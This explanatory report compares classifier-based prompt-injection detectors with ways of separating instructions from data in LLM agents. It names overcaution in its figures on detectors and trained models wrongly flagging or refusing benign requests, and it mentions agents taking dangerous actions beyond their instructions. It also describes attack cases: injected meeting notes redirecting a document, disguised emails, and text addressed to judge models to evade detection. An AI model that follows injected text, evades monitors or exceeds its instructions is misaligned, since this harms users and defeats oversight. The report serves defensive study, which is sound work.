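# Detecting prompt injection with classifiers versus separating instructions from data

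## Prompt injection and two kinds of defence

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts text where the software will pass it to the model as data, and the text changes what the model does, as an instruction would. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in the 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in the CV ordering the model to approve it. The attack can do more harm when the target is an agent, a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as email, files or a browser. It can then make the agent send a message or delete a file.

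Developers have two broad ways to defend an agent. They can add a detector, a classifier that scores text as injection or benign and blocks or flags it above a threshold. Or they can separate instructions from data, which limits the influence of untrusted text however it is worded. A company can use both. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists trained resistance in the model, automated monitoring that blocks attempts, and system protections such as link checks and sandboxing. The dispute is over which defence to rely on against a determined attacker.

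### How an agent assembles its context

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database and reason in text about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. Software outside the model carries out the call. The result goes back into the agent's context, the text the model works from, and the loop starts again.

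After a few rounds, the context holds text from the developer, the user, the model itself, and whoever wrote the web page or email that a tool retrieved. All of it forms one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and markers divide the sequence into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these roles are meant to carry different levels of authority, with the system prompt outranking the user's message and tool results serving as information rather than commands.

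The markers are tokens too, though, and the model has no separate channel for commands. It generates both its replies and its tool calls by repeatedly computing a likely next token from the whole sequence. A sentence from a stranger's web page can therefore affect the next tool call through the same process as a sentence from the user.

### Sending Bob the document

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) discusses an example from a Google DeepMind paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The agent has to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's email address and the document's name from them, fetch the document and send it. Suppose other people can edit the notes.

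Someone who wants the document can interfere in two ways. They can add a sentence to the notes telling the agent to redirect the document or send a different file. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the sentence is in content that the agent retrieves. They can also replace Bob's address with their own. Strictly speaking, this is not an injection, because the agent treats the address as data, as the user intended. The document still goes to the wrong person, and a defence that stops the added sentence may not prevent this.

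The user made the attack possible by leaving two details to the notes. Attacks succeed more often when users delegate more in this way. On the banking tasks in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks instead of only replaying fixed ones, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had fully specified the task. The rate was 66.7% when the user had left the choice of action open, and 23.2% for tasks in between.

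### The name, and the difference from jailbreaking

Preamble reported prompt injection privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before the flaw had a name, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which text submitted to GPT-3 for translation made the model do something else. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" the next day. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both attacks arise when a program joins trusted and untrusted strings.

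In those first cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where a model is likely to retrieve it, without accessing the victim's system. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4. Invisible text on a web page was enough to steer the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. They argued that when a model retrieves outside content, processing that content resembles running arbitrary code.

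Many people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, reserved "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past the safety filters built into a model, and "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that combine a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a third party working against the intent of the user. The definitions differ slightly. A user who subverts a translation app is performing a prompt injection by Willison's definition but not by the other. Both definitions cover indirect prompt injection, which is the main worry for agents.

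A filter trained on jailbreaks may well miss a prompt injection such as a request to look up the latest sales figures and email them to an outside address. The request breaks no content rule and is harmful only because of who wrote it and where the figures would go.

### Two questions about the same notes

Someone who builds a detector has to decide whether a text is malicious. Separating instructions from data instead requires deciding what a text is permitted to influence, and a developer can decide that before anyone has seen the text.

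In Bob's case, the detector sits between the file tool and the model. The classifier scores the notes that the tool returns, and if the score is above the threshold, the software withholds the notes or stops the task. This has a fair chance of catching a crudely worded order to the agent, but a worse chance of catching a sentence that looks like ordinary office business. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one such attack, written as a routine follow-up email about a restructuring, which worked in half of the tests. According to the company, classifiers placed in front of an agent usually miss these attacks because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge. The changed address is even harder to catch, because it is a valid address in the place where an address belongs, and only someone who knows Bob's real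 one could tell that it is wrong.

Detectors also flag harmless text. Meeting notes are full of commands, such as a reminder to send Bob the budget by Friday, and a classifier that has learned to associate commands with attacks may block the notes. Instructions in retrieved text can also change a model's behaviour when nobody intends an attack. Willison recounts how a demonstration chatbot answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a gerbil, because its search had retrieved software release notes containing a sample prompt that asked for a witty gerbil.

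A developer who chooses separation might let the notes supply a file name and a recipient but not add steps to the task. If that boundary holds, an added sentence asking for a second email has no effect, however persuasive it is. But the boundary doesn't block the changed address, because the notes are allowed to supply the recipient. Willison acknowledges this flaw in his own earlier design, in which one model planned without reading untrusted text and another read that text but had no tools. The second model could still return an attacker's address.

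The remedy is to attach a provenance label to the address, recording where it came from, and to have the software ask the user before emailing anyone the user doesn't already trust. This separation can also cause false alarms. Bob's genuine address came from the same editable notes, so if Bob is not a known contact, the rule interrupts the honest request as well. Users who face many such confirmation requests start approving them unread.

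### Separation inside the model and outside it

People use "separation" for two quite different things, and arguments about prompt injection often slide from one to the other.

Separation inside the model uses markers, roles or training to try to make the model treat some text only as data. A developer can wrap the meeting notes in delimiters, or train the model on examples where the right response is to ignore commands in retrieved text. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens (the vectors that represent them) so that data and instructions differ from the first layer onward. In its tests, this improved separation even without dedicated safety training. In all these designs, the model still computes its output from the instructions and data together, and it has only a learned tendency to ignore commands in the data.

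Ye and colleagues measured how weak that tendency can be in models that rely on role markers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. The training data wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. They then took text written in the style of a user and labelled it as tool output. On three models, the probes still gave it a 79% to 88% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most. These results do not count directly against *ASIDE*, which alters the embeddings themselves.

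Enforcement outside the model uses ordinary software to decide which actions and data flows are allowed, whatever the model outputs. Its central part is a reference monitor, which checks every action against a policy and which the model cannot bypass or alter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component in this way. When the agent tries to email Bob, the monitor checks the recipient and the attachment against the policy, whether or not the model is following instructions injected through the notes.

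This gives a guarantee only if the policy is right and every route to the outside world passes through the monitor. In one of the paper's cases, the developers of Claude Code, a programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by mistake let one network command run without it. An injection hidden in a code file could use that command to leak secrets. This attack would exploit the mistake in the rules and would not need a classifier to misjudge any text.

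So a finding that models disregard delimiters is evidence against separation inside the model, but not against the reference monitor. The monitor's guarantee also does not extend to delimiters. Published surveys do not always make this distinction. Wang and colleagues group 41 defences by whether they act on text, on the model or on execution, which puts delimiters in the same class as detectors. Regrouped by what they do, about 14 are detectors, three of which look for signs of injection in the model's internal activations. About 11 use prompts or training to make the model itself more resistant, and 16 work at execution. Some of those 16 have a second language model judge whether an action fits the user's request, which is closer to a classifier for actions than to a fixed rule.

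### How researchers measure a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. In *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark, each attempt pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious action. The attack success rate differs from the share of attacks that a detector misses, because the model may not follow an injection that reaches it. If a detector misses 10% of injections and the model follows a fifth of those, the attack success rate is 2%.

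Two other measures show how much a defence interferes with legitimate use. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate adds up when an agent reads many documents. If the rate is 1% per document and errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 benign documents per task will encounter at least one false alarm in about 40% of tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Task success is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without a defence. *AgentDojo* measures it both with and without attacks.

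Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Static attacks are fixed before the defence is tested, while adaptive attacks are revised using knowledge of it. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, one that marks text in the prompt and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time. Real attackers can also try again, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds a measure that counts a case as a successful attack if any of N separate attempts succeeds.

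A single figure can give a misleading picture of a detector, as the results for PIGuard show. When *AutoDojo* paired PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the success rate of static attacks fell from under 10% to zero. Task success with no attack present also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%, which can happen when a detector wrongly flags harmless input. Attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more often than the static attacks had without a detector.

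## The case for detecting injections with classifiers

Developers compute a detector's score in four main ways. They fine-tune a text encoder, prompt a language model to classify the text, read a model's internal activations, or test whether the text diverts a model from a known task.

### How detectors compute a score

An encoder is a language model that turns a passage into a vector of numbers instead of writing a continuation. To make a detector, a developer takes a pretrained encoder, adds a final layer that outputs the probability of an attack, and trains the result on examples of injections and benign text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from ProtectAI both work this way. Such models are small. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, while the chat models researchers use as judges often have 7 or 8 billion.

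A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an injection. It needs no training examples, but its results depend heavily on the prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four versions of the prompt on about 10,000 texts. With one, the judge caught 11% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of benign texts. With another, it caught 93% of indirect injections but wrongly flagged 18.9% of benign texts, including 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

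Because a judge follows instructions, an attacker can also address it directly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took about 210 malicious inputs and added a sentence addressed to the judge to each one. The share the judge missed rose from 71% to 81%. The same sentence made the attacks easier for encoders to detect. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 56% of the inputs without the sentence and only 4% with it.

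A probe takes a model's activations as input, as in the probes that Ye and colleagues used to measure role confusion. Fomin ran each text through Llama-3.1-8B and took the final layer's activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to separate malicious texts from benign ones. A probe adds very little computation if the agent already runs on a model whose internals the developer can access. Developers who rent a closed model cannot see its activations, so they would have to run a second, open model beside it.

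Known-task tests detect an injection by its effect on a model. The developer gives the model a task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret code, and adds the text being checked. If the code is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably diverted the model. DataSentinel, one such detector, trains the testing model against simulated attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes DataSentinel's method as a game between defender and adversary.

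No detector design is best in every setting. Akinrele and Gowda compared several families of detector and found that encoders had the best results overall, but a much simpler model based only on vocabulary remained competitive on a benchmark full of harmless text that resembles attacks.

### Training data, the threshold and placement

A detector learns only from the examples it is given, and these often differ from what an agent reads. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) assembled 35,000 prompts to train and test detectors, and just over half were injections. The attacks came from three public collections and from templates. About 29% were explicit orders to disregard earlier instructions, and only 10% were inside tool calls or tool responses. Most of the benign examples were chatbot requests taken from four public collections and paraphrased by a language model. An agent reads emails, web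 pages and code, very few of which contain an attack.

The developer also has to choose the threshold. Shire and Kim picked the value that gave the highest F1 on a validation set. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged texts that are injections, and R is recall, the share of injections that the detector flags. F1 is high only when both are high. Biswas instead chose the threshold at which each detector wrongly flagged 1% of a benign sample.

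A classifier's raw scores are hard to interpret. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times from different random starting points. The five detectors performed about equally well, but their best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a score of 0.3 might count as an attack for one detector and as safe for another.

A developer can place a detector before the model, to scan the user's message or a tool's result, or after it, to scan the reply or a proposed tool call. A detector placed before the model can check the attacker's words but not what the agent would do in response, while one placed after it can compare a specific action with the user's request.

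Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a programming agent with checks on both what it reads and what it does. A screening step called a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to any that look like an injection. A separate classifier, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, evaluates risky actions before they run. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to upload passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to comply, the file's wording cannot directly influence the classifier, because the file is not part of its input. The input does include the tool call for the upload, which the user never requested.

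### The main products and their makers' claims

Microsoft's Prompt Shields scans users' messages for attempts to get around a model's rules, and third-party documents for hidden instructions. Developers can apply it to user input or tool responses, and choose whether it blocks suspicious text or only annotates it. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes it as a fine-tuned model that detects and blocks malicious prompts in real time.

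Google Cloud sells a similar service, Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for applications on its own or other companies' clouds. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, customers can set it to act only on near-certain violations, on likely ones too, or on anything even slightly suspicious. The company recommends starting with the middle setting for prompt injection, but acting only on near-certain violations in its own Gemini Enterprise, to avoid false positives. It also notes that Model Armor examines each prompt and each response separately, without the conversation history, and does not decode text in formats such as Base64. Google Cloud nevertheless promises "comprehensive protections against prompt injection" in *Model Armor*. Neither Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields nor Google Cloud's overview gives measured error rates.

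The large AI companies also run detectors, such as OpenAI's automated monitors, inside their own products. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* mentions models built to look for malicious instructions, and claims that Google's defences together make attacks harder and more expensive.

All three companies present detection as one layer among several. Microsoft (2025), for example, combines Prompt Shields with markers around untrusted text, requests for user consent and controls on access to data. Supporters of detectors argue that a classifier removes much of the risk, with drawbacks that developers and users will accept. Because other defenses back it up, they do not have to show that it stops every attack.

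### Why developers choose detectors

Developers can add a detector to an existing agent without changing its tools, prompts or way of planning, much as website owners have put filters in front of vulnerable pages. With Prompt Shields, a developer can do most of the setup on a settings page. Enforcement outside the model takes more work, because somebody has to decide which data may flow into which action and write those decisions as policy.

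Classifiers can also be inexpensive to run. A small encoder needs far less computation than the agent it protects. Anthropic uses a large model to judge actions but saves money by running it in two stages. The first stage answers with a single word, and the model reasons at length only about the actions that stage flags. The two prompts are almost identical, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first. Safe operations such as reading files skip the classifier.

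For agents, the most important advantage of a classifier may be freedom to act. Claude Code normally asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of these requests and become less attentive to them over time. Users can instead isolate the agent's tools in a sandbox, but every new capability then needs configuring, and an agent that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Some users turn off permission checks entirely. A classifier lets the agent try commands that no rule anticipated, and intervenes only when one looks dangerous. Anthropic argues that even an imperfect classifier is worth having if it makes autonomous work much safer than it would be with no checks. The company still advises careful human review for high-stakes systems.

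Detectors can also catch some injections that cause harm only through the text an agent writes. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's reviews, and one review contains an instruction to leave out complaints about bedbugs. If the agent obeys, it writes a misleading summary without making a suspicious tool call, so a reference monitor has nothing to block. A detector that reads the reviews might flag the instruction. Microsoft lists commands to falsify, hide or push particular information among the document attacks that Prompt Shields recognises.

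Detectors can also alert defenders to attacks that fail. When a model ignores an injection, its tool calls look normal, so a defender who watches only those never learns of the attempt. Microsoft connects Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud so that a company can see detections across all its systems. Model Armor has a mode that records suspicious text without blocking it, which Google Cloud recommends for testing a new policy and watching for new kinds of attack. A company with many users can also use these records to spot new attack patterns across its whole user base. For this reason, Willison liked the idea when OpenAI's security chief described a system for quickly blocking attack campaigns. Such a system would not protect the first victims, but it should keep a successful attack from working for long.

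Finally, a detector can improve as its owner collects more attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google does this for the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. Google gathers attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers rewarded for reports, and public disclosures. Its staff reproduce each new attack and use a tool called Simula to generate variants. They retrain the detectors on some of the variants and keep others for testing. Then they simulate attacks on the apps with and without the retrained detectors.

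Gavish does not report how much the detectors improve with each round. He notes that Google can respond to a new attack faster with fixed rules, such as a policy on which tools the assistant may use in sequence, because changing a configuration takes less time than retraining a model. Unlike a quick rule for a single attack, however, retraining may also teach the detector to recognise similar attacks.

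### Errors on harmless text

Anthropic ran its action classifier on 10,000 tool calls that Claude Code had made for the company's employees. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of benign actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased misses, and the full process let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

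These results are good evidence for classifiers that judge actions, but weaker evidence for detectors that look for injected text. The 52 dangerous actions came from agents that had exceeded their instructions with no attacker involved, and Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the probe that scans tool results.

Classifiers can detect injections very well in text similar to their training data. The best of the three that Shire and Kim trained was a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 encoder. On held-out test prompts, it reached an F1 of 0.988 and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the benign ones. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on such benign prompts, it caught 98.4% of injections.

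Shire and Kim then tested the detector on harder benign prompts. They took 872 prompts that mentioned subjects such as security or system prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and the detector flagged 31.4% of them. It also flagged 48.1% of another 600 harmless prompts that the team had written to resemble attacks. The labels seem reliable, since two annotators independently checked a sample of 200 prompts from the combined set and agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases.

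A different threshold would not have fixed this. Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any of their three detectors kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging no more than 10% of the 872 public prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for the DeBERTa detector, 24.1% for a simple model that counts words and word pairs, and 27.7% for DistilBERT, a smaller encoder. Many of the errors were far from the threshold. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector gave 32.1% of all the hard benign prompts a score of 0.9 or higher.

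Vocabulary explains part of the problem. Shire and Kim also tried a plain list of suspicious phrases, which caught 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the hard benign prompts. In the word-counting model, "tool", "internal" and "disregard" all strongly raised the attack score. It gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. A detector is thus especially likely to obstruct people who work on defences against injection.

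Shire and Kim added 419 harmless lookalikes to the DeBERTa detector's training data. Its false-positive rate then fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The lookalikes were much more similar to the team's own prompts than to the public ones. Shire and Kim did not test lookalikes drawn from the public sources, which might have worked better.

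They also ran released detectors at their default thresholds. ProtectAI's detector flagged 8.3% of the public prompts, under the 10% target, but its F1 on the main test was only 0.90 and it missed 14% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% of the public prompts and missed 63% of the attacks.

All these figures for hard benign text come from stress sets, so they do not estimate how often a deployed detector would raise a false alarm. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts for their subject matter, and even within that set the DeBERTa detector flagged 37.0% of prompts from one collection and 4.7% from another. Discussions of system prompts may come up often in an assistant for security engineers but will seldom come up in an agent that books hotels. Operators can also adapt detection to the application. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning, or annotating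 suspicious text instead of blocking it.

### Text and attacks from new sources

Fomin tested how well detectors work on text from datasets they weren't trained on, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts that covered injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and benign material. Fomin measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 in the usual kind of test, where a detector is trained on part of every dataset and tested on the rest. When Fomin instead withheld each dataset from training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUC over all the results fell to 0.912.

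One possible reason is that most of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign text, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset from the same model's activations 89% of the time. This may not be the full explanation, since removing the features that looked most like such shortcuts hardly changed the result. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers work across different sources, and none came close to eliminating the gap.

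One of the benign datasets consists of office emails from Enron, which are much closer to what an agent reads daily than prompts about security are. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of a separate test set of Enron emails when its training data included some emails from the collection, and 17.4% of the Enron emails in the benchmark when its training data included none.

A company that trains a detector on its own harmless traffic should get closer to the lower rate, and it usually has plenty of that traffic. But it can't choose which attacks it will face. The probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one withheld dataset of injections against agents, while the same method on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of them.

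Released products had trouble with indirect injections as well. In Fomin's comparison, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of these attacks and flagged only 0.4% of benign texts. The probe caught 66.7% and flagged 6.8% of benign texts. ProtectAI's detector caught about 8%. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks overall but flagged 82.4% of benign texts, which would make it useless in practice.

Biswas tested how released detectors behave when an operator keeps a fixed threshold, set for each detector to give 1% false positives on ordinary benign prompts. The tests used jailbreaks, benign prompts with words that often appear in injections, and documents with an instruction at the end. Some of those instructions inserted scams or misinformation. Others diverted the model without asking for anything harmful, for example by making it translate its answer or reply in emoji.

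| Detector | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmful instructions in documents missed | Diverting instructions in documents missed | Benign prompts with trigger words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% | 46% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% | 19% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31% | 8% | 47% | 81% | 3% |

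The detectors were good at catching jailbreaks, which resemble the data their makers built them for, and poor at catching instructions inside documents. The surrounding text can even hide an attack from a detector. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either meaningless padding or coherent, harmless text. ProtectAI's detector gave them an average score of 0.600 in the padding and 0.007 in the coherent text. Injections in emails and web pages are usually surrounded by coherent text.

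A defender of these products could object that the diverting instructions were a strange test, since a reply in emoji does little damage and a company may not want its detector to block every odd request for a translation. The samples were also small, with 150 diverting and 60 harmful instructions. But instructions of both kinds worked on real models. When Biswas gave the documents to two small Qwen models with no other defence, a little over 40% of the injections succeeded. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 had missed almost all of the successful ones. ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed between 53% and 68% of them, so each would have stopped between about a third and a half. That would help an operator with no other protection, though nobody would want to rely on either detector alone.

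Biswas mainly emphasizes how confident the detectors were when they missed attacks. The three released detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 1% or less. Low scores were to be expected, because holding false positives to 1% required thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack counts as missed only if its score falls below the threshold. The result still matters for any software that treats the score as a probability. An agent that skips its other checks whenever a detector reports a 1% risk would skip them for many real attacks.

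### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks make up about half of the texts in the benchmarks, or at least a large share. They are probably rarer in real traffic, where a larger share of a classifier's alarms would then be false at the same error rates.

If one document in 10,000 contains an injection, a million documents contain 100 injections. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them, but it also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean documents, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If one document in 100 contains an injection, about half of the same detector's alarms are real.

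| Among a million documents | 1 injection in 10,000 | 1 injection in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Injections | 100 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 95 | 9,500 |
| Missed | 5 | 500 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

If b is the share of documents with an injection, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, this share depends almost entirely on f. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection, this detector could wrongly flag no more than about one benign document in 10,500 for at least half its alarms to be real.

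Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for their DeBERTa detector. With nine benign texts for every injection, 89% of its alarms would be real. The share falls to 43% at 99 to one and 7% at 999 to one. These figures assume the detector's low false-positive rate on familiar text, so the share would be lower for a stream of emails about security.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Security staff who read every alert would have to read more than 10,000 to find 95 attacks, and they would soon stop reading carefully. If the software blocks flagged documents automatically, users lose 1% of their harmless documents at both rates of attack. That loss may be a nuisance in a search tool and unacceptable in a system that processes invoices.

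A developer can reduce both problems by checking the flagged documents again with a better model. Anthropic's second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms from the first. An equal reduction here would leave about 470 false alarms and at most 95 real attacks, and the expensive model would read only about 1% of the documents. Anthropic's figures come from tool calls, so a second check on documents might do better or worse. It would probably also clear a few real attacks by mistake, as Anthropic's did.

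A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A false alarm then usually leads to one extra attempt, whereas a stricter design would end the task.

A second check on flagged documents can't catch missed injections, because the detector has already passed those documents as safe. The 95% recall figure also holds only if attackers keep sending the same mix of attacks. An attacker who can test attempts against the detector will send more of the kind it misses.

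## The case for training models to separate instructions from data

Supporters of separation inside the model argue that the agent's model is best placed to decide which instructions to follow because it reads a text while doing the user's task, which a detector does not do. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a user who asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their game. If a web page has an instruction to click a link for the score, the agent should follow it, because that serves the request. If the same page has an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger, the agent should not follow it. To tell the two apart, the model has to understand both instructions and what the user wanted.

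Unlike a reference monitor, a model that ignores injected instructions also protects the text it writes, such as the summary of hotel reviews.

Developers have tried to separate instructions from data at four levels: marking untrusted text in the prompt, training the model to rank its sources, fine-tuning it on a separate channel for data, and changing the network so that every token carries its role.

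### How to measure separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They describe a model as a function g that takes an instruction and some data and returns a probability for every possible output. To test it, they take an instruction s, data d and a probe x, which here means a short extra request that has nothing to do with the task. They run the model once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instruction, and compare the outputs:

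sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

The plus sign joins two texts, D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the average runs over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that pasted its two inputs together would behave the same way both times and score 0, while one that followed probes in the instruction but never in the data would score high.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, because it has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer, which they call a witness. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. Utility is the share of all cases in which the model gives the witness when the probe is in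 the instruction. The practical separation score is the share of the cases counted in utility in which the witness disappears when the probe moves to the data.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they appear in the instruction, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they appear in the data. Its utility is 80%, and its separation is 20/80, or 25%, since it doesn't answer the other 20 in the data.

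The team's dataset, SEP, has 9,160 cases. With no special prompt, nine models of the time scored between 13.3% and 73.2% for separation. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below GPT-3.5's 56.6%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that larger models do worse because they are better at carrying out two tasks at once. None of the models had a channel reserved for data, so the team put the data in the user's message. This made the test harder, because models normally find instructions to follow there. The probes are also harmless, so the score cannot be read as an attack success rate.

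### Marking external text

Spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft, changes only the input. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each with a note in the system prompt telling the model not to obey the marked text. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words. Encoding converts the text into a format such as Base64, which the model has to decode.

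The team tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without these defences, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the instruction at least half of the time when summarising the documents. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not harm the model's performance on four language benchmarks, but encoding harmed it badly. GPT-4 coped well with encoded text on most of the benchmarks.

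Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the marker can forge it. They suggest choosing a new random marker for every request, so that an attacker has a one in Nᵏ chance of guessing k characters from a set of N. Researchers still use plain delimiters because they need no fine-tuning or second model. *RAISED* (2026) uses them in its work on training agents.

It is less clear why marking works. Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If Microsoft's version works for the same reason, it only makes injected instructions harder for the model to recognise, without training the model to treat text differently depending on its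 source.

The benefit also varies greatly between models. Zverev and colleagues put tags around the data, added a warning, and chose the best wording for each model. GPT-4's separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, while the average for seven open models rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the team had used it to write much of the dataset.

### Ranking the sources

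Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used two kinds of example to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages, user messages and tool results. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The team split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the team trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

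Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attacks that the team had deliberately left out of the training data, including injections in the results of tools other than the browser. On most tests the model followed harmless instructions almost as often as before, but it did worse on two sets designed to provoke needless refusals. It had not learned the judgement in the basketball example, because the team had trained it to ignore every instruction on a web page.

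*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's more recent training, which now ranks instructions from system to developer to user to tool. The paper defines the allowed responses by starting with all possible responses and going down the ranks, keeping at each step only those that also satisfy that role's instructions. If none of the remaining responses satisfy them, the model ignores that role's instructions and the set of allowed responses stays the same.

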